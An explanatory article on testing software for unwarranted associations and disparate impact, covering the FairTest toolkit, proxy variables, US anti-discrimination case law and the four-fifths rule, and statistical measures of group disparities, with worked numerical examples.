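# Unwarranted associations: testing data and model outputs for disparate impact, offensive labels and uneven error rates

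## What an unwarranted association is

An unwarranted association is a statistical link between a protected attribute, such as race, sex or age, and a computer program's outputs about people. The link appears in a meaningful group of those people, and no acceptable factor explains it. *Discovering Unwarranted Associations in Data-Driven Applications with the FairTest Testing Toolkit* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) introduced the term along with FairTest, a software tool that searches a program's outputs for such links and reports them to the programmer as bugs. The paper's leading examples were two incidents that were well covered in the press.

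In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, found that Google's new Photos app had grouped pictures of him and a friend, both Black, under the heading "Gorillas". The app had assigned the label automatically. According to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*, Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, replied to Alciné on Twitter about two hours later and asked for permission to examine the data in his account. Google promised to fix the error, which Zunger described as "high on my list of bugs you 'never' want to see happen" in a remark quoted in the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*.

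In the other case, from 2012, Wall Street Journal reporters found that the website of Staples, an American office-supplies retailer, estimated where each visitor was and varied its prices accordingly. Visitors within about 20 miles of a rival's shop usually saw a discount. Poorer people tend to live farther from those shops, so the areas that got the discount had higher average incomes than the areas that did not. The newspaper described this as an apparently unintended side effect. Staples and the other companies in the investigation replied that their online prices mirrored what physical shops do and reflected the cost of doing business in different places, according to *WSJ finds websites base varying prices, offers on user data*, a summary from the association Investigative Reporters and Editors.

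A usable definition has to cover both cases, which are less alike than they look. Google's own staff immediately agreed that the label was a malfunction. Staples' pricing rule, however, worked as its designers intended, and whether its effect on poorer customers was a fault depends on whether a customer's distance from a competitor's store is a good enough reason to charge people differently.

### The definition

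*FairTest*, the 2017 version of the work by Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, defines an unwarranted association as a statistically significant association between a protected attribute and an algorithm's output that holds in a meaningful subgroup of users and has no accompanying explanatory factor.

*Association* here means any statistical dependence. If knowing a person's race improves a guess about the price that person will see, race and price are associated. This is true whether the program uses race directly or through a related variable, and whether or not anyone intended it. "Statistically significant" means that chance alone would seldom produce an association this strong.

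The link must be between a *protected attribute* and an *output*. Which attributes deserve protection depends on law, policy and context, and they can include attributes the law doesn't protect. For example, Tramèr and colleagues treated income as protected alongside race when they tested a simulated version of Staples' pricing. The output can be a decision, a price, a score or a label. It can also be the size of the program's error, because a wrong medical prediction is of little use to the patient.

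The *subgroup* condition allows for harm that a national average hides, and it also limits which groups can be tested. If any set of customers could count as a group, someone could pick out the poor customers who paid more and the rich customers who paid less, creating a perfect association between income and price even if none existed overall. Tramèr and colleagues therefore allow only groups defined by a few stated attributes, such as researchers aged 50 or under.

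An *explanatory factor* is a characteristic on which it is acceptable to differentiate, even if groups then fare differently. The authors relate it to the legal idea of business necessity but decline to say which factors qualify. This matters a good deal in the Staples case, because if a shop sets prices purely by distance from a rival, everyone at the same distance pays the same, and accepting distance as an explanatory factor is enough to remove the association.

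### An example in numbers

The test uses four letters for the roles that data play: S for the protected attribute, O for the output, X for the contextual attributes that divide people into subgroups, and E for the explanatory factors. Suppose an online shop sends discount codes to some of its customers. The shop wants to know whether it treats men and women equally, so S is sex and O is whether a customer got a code. Its records also include each customer's state and age, which are X. The shop considers it fair to favour members of its loyalty programme, so membership is E.

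In one state the records look like this:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Got a code | 240 | 300 |
| Got no code | 760 | 700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

This is a contingency table, which counts the people in each combination of two characteristics. Codes went to 24% of the women and 30% of the men, a gap of 6 percentage points.

The p-value helps judge whether that gap could be due to chance. It is the probability of data at least as extreme as these if there were no association. Here it is about 0.0025, so a shop that ignored sex would see a gap at least this wide, in either direction, in roughly one of every 400 samples. Researchers commonly call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which is also FairTest's default threshold. A p-value of 0.0025 is often misread as a 0.25% chance that there is no association.

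A confidence interval shows how large the gap may be. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. For these customers the interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. With the same percentages but only 100 women and 100 men, the p-value would be about 0.34 and the interval would run from 6 points in the women's favour to 18 in the men's, so we could conclude very little from the data. In a very large sample, by contrast, even a tiny gap can have a very small p-value, as happened with the nationwide result in the Staples simulation.

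Suppose E is membership of the loyalty programme, to which 500 of the men but only 350 of the women belong. The shop sends codes to half of the members and a tenth of the non-members of each sex. The gap disappears when we compare men and women with the same membership status, so by the definition there is no unwarranted association. The arithmetic doesn't show whether membership should be on the list of acceptable factors. If the shop had recruited its members mainly at men's football matches, the figures would be the same, but the case for accepting membership as a factor would be weaker.

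### The method, step by step

The testing procedure has five steps. A developer begins by collecting data on real users and the outputs they received, and by choosing a quantity, O, to test. O should depend on what matters to the user. For a discount, O can be the output itself, because a discount is worth much the same to everyone who gets it. For a health prediction, the error is a better choice.

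Next, the developer states the explanatory factors, either because the application requires them or because an earlier result gives reason to suspect one of them. Third, the developer chooses a measure that fits the type of data. A simple comparison of rates suits a yes-or-no output and two groups, while ages and error sizes need a measure that handles numbers on a scale. The developer then runs the test over the whole population and over subgroups that the tool forms from X, with corrections for the large number of comparisons. FairTest returns a list of associations, strongest first, and the developer decides which are faults and which are admissible.

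The last step is to repeat the test. Developers do this after adding to E an overlooked factor that they suspect explains a finding, or to check whether a change to the program has removed the association. Each round needs data that earlier rounds did not use, because a hypothesis formed by looking at a set of records will tend to fit those records.

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish three kinds of investigation. In Testing, developers check a link they already suspect, such as one between income and price. In Discovery, they search a large set of possible labels for those that go disproportionately to one group. This suits a case like Google Photos, where the engineers presumably had no reason to check that tag. In Error Profiling, they look for groups for whom a program makes mistakes more often.

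### Unfairness as a bug

Tramèr and colleagues deliberately called these links bugs because they wanted programmers to look for them before release and fix them as urgently as crashes and slow performance. The idea has since become a small field of software engineering. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 100 papers on the subject, 89% of them published since 2019. It defines a fairness bug as any imperfection in a software system that causes a mismatch between the system's actual behaviour and the fairness conditions required of it. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) adds that bias also makes a model worse at its task, because a biased model has trouble correctly giving favourable labels to disadvantaged groups and unfavourable labels to advantaged groups.

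The analogy is weak at the word "required", because a fairness bug is a bug only relative to a standard that somebody has chosen. An ordinary test feeds a program one input and compares the result with a known right answer, whereas a fairness test has to compare outputs across groups. Chen and colleagues point out that there are several definitions of fairness, some of which no program can satisfy together. Even after a team has settled on one, how large a gap should count as a violation can depend heavily on context, according to *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025). Nobody disputed the standard in the case of the Google label, but the dispute over Staples' prices was entirely about which standard to apply.

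### Why deleting the attribute fails

Fairness through unawareness, which means leaving protected attributes such as race and sex out of a program's inputs, can fail because other inputs may be proxies. A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. Staples's pricing rule used customers' locations rather than their incomes, but location was a proxy for income. Hiring has the same problem, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes, because a résumé without gender or ethnicity may still reveal where the applicant lives.

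Removing a protected attribute from a dataset can leave enough information to predict it. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from everything else in a dataset. They scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the groups. For gender, the score was 0.93 in the Adult data, a set of US census records, and 0.998 in a collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Race was harder to predict from the Compas data on reoffending, with a score of 0.69, so the strength of proxies varies a great deal between datasets.

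The same researchers then showed that models can reproduce bias against women through strong proxies for gender. They relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners, then trained models to predict high income from the non-protected attributes alone. On unaltered test data, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners correctly identified rose from 8 percentage points to 21. In the same test on Folktables, an employment dataset with weak proxies for ethnicity, the corresponding gap stayed at 5 points. Removing the features most closely tied to the protected attribute reduced the effect of the biased labels.

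If the proxies are deleted too, it is hard to know where to stop. Sharma (2026), who works for the lending company Upstart, gives the example of length of credit history in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. It reveals age, but it also helps predict repayment, so removing it makes predictions less accurate. Some proxies are also hard to spot. Several inputs that look harmless individually can identify a group together, and an input can look harmless on average when only a few of its values are revealing. For example, most people's surnames may reveal little about their group, while some people's identify it almost with certainty.

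To catch revealing values, Sharma finds the value, or range of values, where the protected group is most concentrated and flags the input if that concentration passes a threshold. The threshold must depend on the group's size. Under a flat rule of 95% membership, a value would have to be 19 times as common inside the group as outside it if the group makes up half the population, but about 614 times as common if the group makes up 3%. Sharma instead fixes this ratio, the strength of evidence B, and sets the threshold for a group with population share π at Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ). With B at 19, the threshold is 95% for the larger group and about 37% for the smaller.

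### Why fake profiles can miss the link

Researchers who study websites from outside often test them with invented users, creating profiles that differ in only one respect and comparing the results. This works well for finding out whether a service uses a given attribute, but poorly for finding proxies. Two fake Staples customers at the same address, one rich and one poor, would have seen the same price. Price is linked to income only because rich and poor people live in different places, and invented profiles lack that pattern unless the experimenter builds it in. Chen and colleagues list the same weakness in tests that change only the sex or race in a person's record. FairTest uses data from real users for this reason.

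### What the authors leave out

Testing on real data depends on certain conditions. Tramèr and colleagues assume an honest developer who wants to find the problem, and do not try to catch a company that designs its program to hide one. They also assume that the developer knows users' protected attributes or can get them. User profiles may contain them, census figures can sometimes stand in, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest a trusted outside body that would collect the information and run the tests for the developer. A firm that deletes race from its records, even with good intentions, loses the data it needs to check for racial disparities. The tests also cannot detect problems affecting very small groups, such as a film recommender that serves one particular person badly.

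FairTest detects unwarranted associations but does not repair them. Its debugging consists of testing explanatory factors, which can show that a third characteristic accounts for a disparity but cannot identify other causes, such as too little training data for a minority. FairTest's authors think a fix often becomes apparent once the developer understands the bug.

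## Disparate impact in law and how the test follows it

More than forty years before FairTest, American courts were already dealing with neutral rules that harm particular groups. They distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, as when a manager rejects an applicant for being a woman. Disparate impact arises when an organisation applies the same practice to everyone, but the practice falls more heavily on a protected group and lacks sufficient justification. A plaintiff has to prove a discriminatory intent or motive for disparate treatment, but not for disparate impact.

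An association between race and a program's output can come from intentional discrimination or from a neutral practice that has a disparate impact, and testers cannot tell which from the outputs alone. The difference matters in court because an employer can defend a disparate impact by showing a business need for the practice, but cannot use that defence against a claim of intentional discrimination.

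### How the proof took shape

The Supreme Court set out the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). In the 1950s Duke Power restricted Black employees at a North Carolina power station to the Labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. From 1955 it also required a high-school diploma for work outside Labor. On 2 July 1965, the day the ban on employment discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act took effect, the company added two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had a diploma, against 18% of Black men. In federal figures on tests of this kind, 58% of white people passed, against 6% of Black people.

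The lower courts had found no intention to discriminate, and the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The Supreme Court held unanimously that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful. Nobody had studied whether the requirements predicted job performance, and employees who had never met them were doing the work satisfactorily. After *Griggs*, an employer whose requirement screened out Black applicants at a much higher rate than white applicants had to show that it was related to the job.

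*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made such cases harder to win. At two companies' salmon canneries in Alaska, Filipinos and Alaska Natives held most of the unskilled jobs on the canning line, while mostly white workers held the better-paid jobs elsewhere. The plaintiffs relied on this contrast, but the Court rejected it as a basis for comparison, five votes to four. The companies recruited many line workers through a largely nonwhite union, so the contrast might have disappeared if they had stopped using the union, even if they filled the better-paid jobs in the same way. The Court wanted a comparison between the people hired for the better-paid jobs and the people qualified for them.

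The ruling also required plaintiffs to link the disparity to a specific hiring practice. The employer now only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, which the plaintiff then had to overcome. A plaintiff who failed to do so could still win by proposing another practice that had less racial effect and served the employer equally well.

In the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, Congress declared that *Wards Cove* had weakened civil rights protections. The Act restored the concept of business necessity from *Griggs* and the other cases before *Wards Cove*, and it put the burden of proving business necessity back on the employer. Plaintiffs still had to identify a specific practice, unless the elements of the decision process could not be separated for analysis. Congress referred courts to the law on alternative practices as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove*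 decision.

The Court extended the doctrine to housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015). A nonprofit accused a Texas agency of steering tax credits for low-income housing towards mostly Black inner-city areas. The agency had approved credits for 49.7% of proposed non-elderly units in areas that were less than 10% white, but for only 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white. The trial court ruled for the nonprofit because the agency had not proved that it lacked a less discriminatory alternative. An appeals court reversed, holding that the plaintiff had to prove that one existed, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal.

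The justices ruled five to four that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. They also set a "robust causality requirement", under which a claim based on a statistical disparity must fail unless the plaintiff can identify a policy that caused the disparity. The Court acknowledged, in a passage quoted in *Fair Housing Act*, a digest of the ruling, that this can be difficult when many factors influence a decision, such as where to build homes. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, argues that the requirement has led courts to analyse disparities without regard to the history of segregation.

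### The three steps and their counterparts

The U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (2008) contains the three-step structure Congress adopted for Title VII. The table compares these steps with the test for unwarranted associations.

| Step under Title VII | Who must prove it | Counterpart in the test |
|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparity | Plaintiff | An association between S and O, without proof of what caused it |
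| The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity | Employer | An explanatory factor, E, without proof that it is needed |
| A less discriminatory alternative exists, and the employer refuses to adopt it | Plaintiff | None |

An explanatory factor is a weaker justification than the employer's defence, because putting a factor into E doesn't show that it is related to the job. Suppose Duke Power had applied its diploma rule evenly and then tested its promotions with the diploma as E. People with the same schooling would have had the same chances regardless of race, so the test would have found no unwarranted association. But the Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that the diploma mattered to the work.

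Another difference is that an employer in court has to defend its reason against an opponent and convince a judge, whereas a developer using FairTest can add a factor to E without convincing anyone. Running the test with and without E is a sensible precaution, because the report then shows both the original disparity and what remains after the adjustment.

The test has no equivalent of the law's last step, since Tramèr and colleagues leave repairs to the developer. A finding doesn't show whether the company could have met the same need with less harm.

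### A hiring example

Employers often want to predict which applicants will stay in a job. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes Evolv, a company that built a tool to do this. Evolv found that the distance between an employee's home and workplace was one of the best predictors of who would leave. It dropped distance from the tool because racial segregation in housing can make distance a proxy for race. Other companies continued to use distance.

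A hypothetical call centre keeps distance as a variable in its model. It receives applications from 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people and invites 840 of the 2,000 to interview.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants living within 10 miles | 700 | 400 |
| Invited from within 10 miles | 420 | 240 |
| Applicants living farther away | 300 | 600 |
| Invited from farther away | 60 | 120 |
| All invited | 480 (48%) | 360 (36%) |

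With race as S and the invitation as O, the test finds a gap of 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 16 points, p-value below one in a million). If the developer adds distance to E, the association disappears, because the model invites 60% of nearby applicants and 20% of distant ones regardless of race. Whether the call centre has an unwarranted association therefore depends only on whether distance belongs in E.

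Suppose a rejected Black applicant sues. She identifies the use of distance as the practice and presents the same figures. The Black applicants' rate is 75% of the white applicants' rate, which is also below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb for adverse impact. If she can show that the distance criterion produced the gap, the call centre has to justify using the criterion. It might produce records showing that 70% of its nearby recruits stay for a year, compared with 55% of those who live farther away. How strong such evidence must be is disputed, but suppose the court accepts it.

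The applicant can still win. She might propose that the call centre ask applicants whether they can reliably get to work for their shifts, instead of using distance. Suppose a trial of this screen also leads to 840 invitations and the same rate of staying for a year, but the invitations go to 440 white and 400 Black applicants. The gap has shrunk from 12 points to 4 at no loss to the business. If the call centre refuses to switch, it can be liable even though distance was a job-related criterion. If a developer had put distance into E, the test would not have revealed this risk.

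### Where the law and the test part

In court, the plaintiff must show that a particular practice caused the disparity. Association alone is weaker evidence, since a difference between groups can have causes outside the defendant's control. In the Texas case, one appeals judge suggested that the housing agency would not be liable if federal law left it no meaningful choice about where to award credits. A test on the agency's decisions would find the same association whether or not the agency had that choice.

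The focus on particular practices can also help plaintiffs. In *Wards Cove* the Supreme Court repeated an earlier holding that an employer cannot escape liability by pointing to a racially balanced workforce if one of its hiring practices deprives minorities of opportunities. Suppose an automated filter rejects Black applicants disproportionately, but interviewers then hire enough of those who remain to offset the disparity. A developer who uses the final hiring decision as O will find no disparity, but an applicant rejected by the filter may still have a case. To follow the law more closely, the developer would have to test every stage separately.

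It is less clear what counts as a particular practice inside a machine-learning model. If a model combines hundreds of inputs into a score, a plaintiff might be unable to show what any one of them contributed. A court could use the statutory exception for inseparable elements to treat the whole model as one practice, as the test does. But if a company applies a clear cut-off before the model runs, the plaintiff may have to show the effect of that cut-off separately.

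The test also compares everyone in the data, while a court compares people qualified for the job. If a nursing post requires a licence, unlicensed applicants don't belong in the legal comparison, and including them could create a disparity or hide one. A developer can get closer to the court's approach by testing only licensed applicants or by including the licence in E. But if an employer discourages qualified people from applying, a test on its applicant records will miss them.

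The law covers only certain activities and attributes. Title VII concerns employment and protects race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and the Fair Housing Act concerns housing. The "Gorillas" tag in Google Photos was plainly an unwarranted association, but it denied nobody a job or a home, and neither does a health model that makes larger errors for older patients. Title VII does not protect income, so Staples' poorer customers could not have based a claim on it even if Staples had been hiring rather than setting prices. An uneven error rate becomes relevant to Title VII when the errors keep people out of jobs, for example because a hiring model underrates qualified Black applicants and the employer selects fewer of them.

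### Why data mining fits the doctrine badly

Data mining means searching past records for patterns that help predict future cases. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) argues that Title VII would appear to permit many of the results of data mining. Courts and federal guidelines accept that a practice can be a business necessity if it predicts how people will do in a job, and data mining is designed to find such predictors. The correlations it finds may still reflect past prejudice, other people's discrimination or flaws in the data.

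Their testimony distinguishes models that are too good from models that are not good enough. A model that is too good predicts accurately through a proxy, as the call centre's did. The employer can cite that accuracy as a defence, so the dispute shifts to whether the predicted trait matters enough to the job. Barocas and Selbst think the doctrine does not handle such cases cleanly, because the model has correctly identified an unequal distribution of the trait the employer wants.

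A model that predicts poorly should be easier to challenge, since an employer will have trouble defending it, but bad data can hide how poor its predictions are. Suppose managers have consistently rated disabled workers lower than equally productive colleagues. A model trained on those ratings learns to prefer applicants without disabilities, and it looks accurate if the employer checks its predictions against more of the same ratings. Ceccon and colleagues could measure the harm in their relabelling experiment because they had kept the original records, but an employer usually has no unbiased records to compare with.

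The same bias can make the test miss a disparity. Comparing the selection rates of disabled and non-disabled applicants would reveal the gap, because the comparison doesn't rely on the ratings. But if a developer tested promotions and entered past ratings as an explanatory factor, the gap could disappear, because the biased ratings would account for it.

A model can also rely on information that is too coarse. Employers often give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's college, which costs nothing to check but may reveal little about job skills. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious colleges at lower rates, so employers who rely on reputation will overlook skilled applicants from those groups more often. More detailed information could correct this, but Barocas and Selbst point out that collecting it may cost more than employers are willing to pay.

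### Looking for a less discriminatory model

The obvious alternative to a faulty model is a corrected one, but Barocas and Selbst doubt that plaintiffs will often be able to prove that it exists. If nobody can identify the mechanism behind the disparity, a court is unlikely to find that the employer refused to fix it. Many employers also buy their software from a vendor and have no access to its workings, so it is even harder to argue that they refused a better version.

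A developer is in a much stronger position to search for alternatives. Barocas and Selbst note that employers can make hiring decisions in many sound ways, so data miners can try several definitions of a good employee and see how each affects protected groups. The call centre, for example, could train models to predict a year's stay, customer satisfaction or the number of problems solved, and could also vary the inputs. It would then measure each model's business performance and its gap between groups, discard the models that performed worse than the current one, and choose the remaining model with the smallest gap. FairTest could measure the gaps, but the developer would have to supply the candidate models and the standard of performance.

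Among a hundred models, a few will combine good performance with a small gap partly by luck, so the developer needs to check the chosen model on fresh data. An unsuccessful search is weak evidence that no better model exists, because the developer may not have tried it. The result also depends on how much performance the company is willing to give up. If the model with the smallest gap loses half a percentage point in retention, someone has to decide whether it still meets the business need.

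The U.S. Code also prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even though this may look like the simplest repair. In 2009 the Supreme Court found that a fire department had committed disparate treatment when it declined to promote white firefighters because it feared a disparate-impact suit over its promotion tests. A company that discovers an association would therefore be safer looking for a better rule that applies to everyone than changing the results for one group.

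The alternative can be a change to the workplace instead of another model. Barocas and Selbst observe that data mining takes working conditions as given, although employers can change them through training, more family-friendly arrangements or a more welcoming workplace. If the call centre ran a bus from the districts where its distant applicants live, distance might stop predicting who leaves. Searching among models trained on the old records would not reveal that option.

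## Measuring an association and judging its size

A developer comparing candidate models can measure the gap between groups as a difference or a ratio, and the choice can change which model looks fairest. The call centre invited 48% of its white applicants and 36% of its Black applicants, a difference of 12 percentage points and a ratio of 0.75. A stricter model that invited 20% of white applicants and 12% of Black applicants would have a smaller difference, 8 points, but a lower ratio, 0.6, which means a larger relative gap.

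### Three groups of simulated customers

Tramèr and colleagues used US census statistics to simulate customers for a pricing rule like Staples', which gave discounts near Office Depot shops and charged a high price elsewhere. FairTest then compared people with incomes below $50,000 with people who earned more. The table covers the whole test population and the two subgroups at the top of FairTest's list. FairTest calculated the intervals and p-values and corrected them for the number of comparisons it made. The other measures are calculated from its counts.

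| | White Californians | Black men in New York | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23,532 | 2,198 | 494,436 |
| High price, lower income | 606 of 7,722 (7.8%) | 52 of 1,253 (4.2%) | 15,301 of 249,468 (6.1%) |
| High price, higher income | 691 of 15,810 (4.4%) | 8 of 945 (0.8%) | 13,867 of 244,968 (5.7%) |
| Difference | 3.5 points | 3.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Ratio of high-price rates | 1.8 | 4.9 | 1.08 |
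| Ratio of discount rates | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.995 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.011 | 0.046 | 0.0002 |
| 95% interval for that measure | 0.0051 to 0.0203 | 0.0040 to 0.0975 | 0.0001 to 0.0005 |
| P-value | 2 × 10⁻²⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

### Differences and ratios

The two simplest measures compare the probability of one output, o, in two groups, s₁ and s₂:

Difference = Pr(o | s₁) − Pr(o | s₂)

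Ratio = Pr(o | s₁) / Pr(o | s₂)

FairTest subtracts 1 from the ratio, so that zero means no association on either measure.

Among white Californians, lower-income customers were 1.8 times as likely as higher-income ones to get the high price, a difference of 3.5 percentage points. If they had faced the same rate as higher-income customers, about 270 fewer of the 7,722 lower-income customers would have got the high price. The ratio doesn't show how many people are affected, since rates of 0.2% and 0.1% have a ratio of 2 but differ by only one person in a thousand. But a difference of one point means little if the rates are 51% and 50%, and a great deal if they are 1.1% and 0.1%.

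The ratio also depends on which outcome the developer counts. About 92.2% of the lower-income group and 95.6% of the higher-income group got the discount, a ratio of 0.96. The poorer customers were 80% more likely to pay the high price, but only 4% less likely to get the discount. The difference is 3.5 points for either outcome, and only its sign changes.

### Mutual information

With five racial groups and four prices, there is no single difference to report. Mutual information (MI) handles such tables by comparing how often each combination of group and output occurs with how often it would occur if the two were independent:

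MI = Σ Pr(o, s) ln [Pr(o, s) / (Pr(o) Pr(s))]

The sum runs over every combination of o and s. If o and s are independent, Pr(o, s) equals Pr(o) Pr(s), so every logarithm is zero and so is MI. Lower-income people who got the high price make up 2.6% of the white Californians, but independence would predict 1.8%. Summing over all four combinations gives an MI of about 0.0024.

This figure is hard to interpret because the highest possible MI varies from one dataset to another. FairTest therefore divides MI by the smaller of the entropies of S and O. Entropy, H(O) = −Σ Pr(o) ln Pr(o), measures how uncertain an output is. It is zero if everybody gets the same price and highest if all the prices are equally common. For white Californians, the entropy of income is 0.633 and that of price is 0.213, so normalised mutual information (NMI) is 0.0024 / 0.213, or about 0.011. This means that learning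 a person's income group removes about 1.1% of the uncertainty about the price.

That value is less negligible than it sounds, because an NMI of 1 is the wrong yardstick here. Only 1,297 white Californians got the high price, and even if all of them had been in the lower-income group, NMI would have been about 0.30. NMI is more useful for comparing subgroups than for explaining to a manager how bad a disparity is.

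NMI also has no direction, so a developer has to look at the table to find out which group is worse off. It ignores order, so it treats income brackets, for example, as unrelated categories. Because an estimate of MI can't fall below zero, random variation in a small sample will usually produce a positive value even if there is no association.

### Correlation

A table with a row for every possible age or error size would be mostly empty, so for these FairTest uses Pearson's correlation:

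r = Cov(S, O) / (σ_S σ_O)

The covariance, Cov(S, O), is positive if above-average values of S tend to go with above-average values of O. Dividing it by the standard deviations of S and O, which measure how widely each varies, gives r, a number between −1 and 1. If r is −1 or 1, all the points lie on a straight line.

S and O can be dependent even when their correlation is zero. Suppose a health model predicts hospital visits for equal numbers of patients aged 20, 50 and 80. It is wrong by two visits for the youngest and oldest patients and right for those in the middle. Age completely determines the error, yet the correlation is zero because the error falls and then rises by the same amount. Tramèr and colleagues accept this weakness because they are looking for associations, not proving independence, and because correlation is easy to interpret. A developer can guard against it by plotting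 the errors against age or comparing age bands.

Correlation doesn't measure how much the output changes either. If errors grew by exactly a hundredth of a visit with each decade of age, r would be 1, although the effect would be trivial. A few extreme values can also change r a lot. None of these measures is practical for finding suspicious labels among hundreds, so FairTest uses a form of regression for that.

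### What a small p-value means in a large sample

In the whole simulated population, the gap is only half a point and the NMI is only 0.0002, but the p-value is still tiny because the data includes 494,436 people. A p-value depends on both the size of an association and the amount of data, so a developer cannot tell from the p-value alone which of them made it small.

A weak association can still affect many people. With the half-point gap, lower-income customers faced about 1,200 more high prices than they would have at the higher-income rate. This is over four times the figure for white Californians. A company deciding where to change its prices might care more about the strong local effect, while one estimating refunds would care about the total.

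The pricing rule always gives the same price at the same address, so chance enters through which customers end up in the data. In more elaborate audits, regulators and researchers often fit a regression of prices on a protected attribute and accepted risk factors, then use a formula for the margin of error that assumes prices vary randomly. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, derived a formula for fixed prices and applied it to quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers. The correction widened some margins of error and narrowed others, by a factor of up to 2.6. A simple comparison of two rates in a random sample of customers doesn't have this problem.

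### The four-fifths rule

American employment regulators chose to start with the size of the gap rather than its p-value. Their rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice issued in *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (EEOC, 1978). Despite moves to rescind the Guidelines, the Labor Department's copy was still in force in June 2026, according to *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

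To apply the rule, an employer divides the number of people selected from each group by the number who applied, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally regard a result below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The last three rates are 85%, 80% and 75% of the white rate, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians. The agencies described the rule as a practical way to focus on serious discrepancies, not a legal definition or permission to discriminate by up to 20%.

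The regulation, as printed by the EEOC (2024), allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions have discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting programme has made the pool of applicants unusual. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies can look at results over a longer period or from similar employers.

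In one of the agencies' examples from 1979, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, so the ratio is 75%. But if the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, Black applicants would have had the higher rate. The agencies would not infer adverse impact from these figures alone, though a lower rate that persisted over time would change their view.

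In another example, the gap passes the rule. Suppose a ban on applicants with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of about 94%. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the national sample is large and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. This reasoning compares rejection rates instead of selection rates.

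The simulated Staples prices have the same pattern. The four-fifths rule applies to employment, not shop prices, but if we treat a discount as a selection, the ratio for white Californians is 0.96, well above the rule's 0.8 threshold, despite a p-value near 10⁻²⁴. If we count high prices instead, the less affected group's rate is only 56% of the other group's.

The agencies preferred a fixed ratio to a significance test because, in a small sample, a significance test is likely to miss even a large real difference. But the fixed ratio has a high rate of false alarms. If an employer selects from two groups of 50 applicants, and every applicant has a 20% chance of selection, the lower selection rate will be under 80% of the higher one more than half the time. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* reports simulations in which the rule often indicated adverse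 impact even though the underlying populations did not differ. Adding significance tests removed many of these false positives.

The rule can also overlook narrower groups. The agencies did not require employers to compare groups such as Black women and white men, because they thought a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one on a combination of the two. The Staples simulation gives some reason to doubt this, because the gap was half a point nationally but more than three points in particular groups.

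### Counting standard deviations

Courts have widely approved of the four-fifths rule but warned against applying it mechanically, according to the National Law Review. Some also ask whether a result is two or more standard deviations from the result expected by chance. This method comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a U.S. Supreme Court case about the selection of grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population but only 39% of the people called for jury duty (339 of 870).

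Random selection would have produced about 688 members of the group. The standard deviation of such a count is √(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of people called and p is the group's share of the population. Here it is about 12, so the shortfall of 349 people was about 29 standard deviations. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, decided the same year, the Supreme Court discussed a similar test for the share of Black teachers in a Missouri school district.

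These cases compare one group's share with its share of an outside population. To compare the selection rates of two groups of applicants, the usual formula is:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the rate for both groups combined. The Labor Department's Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs treats a z of 2.0 or more, in either direction, as statistically significant, according to its *employee selection procedures*. For pools of fewer than 30 people, it uses Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly from the possible ways of distributing the same number of selections between the groups.

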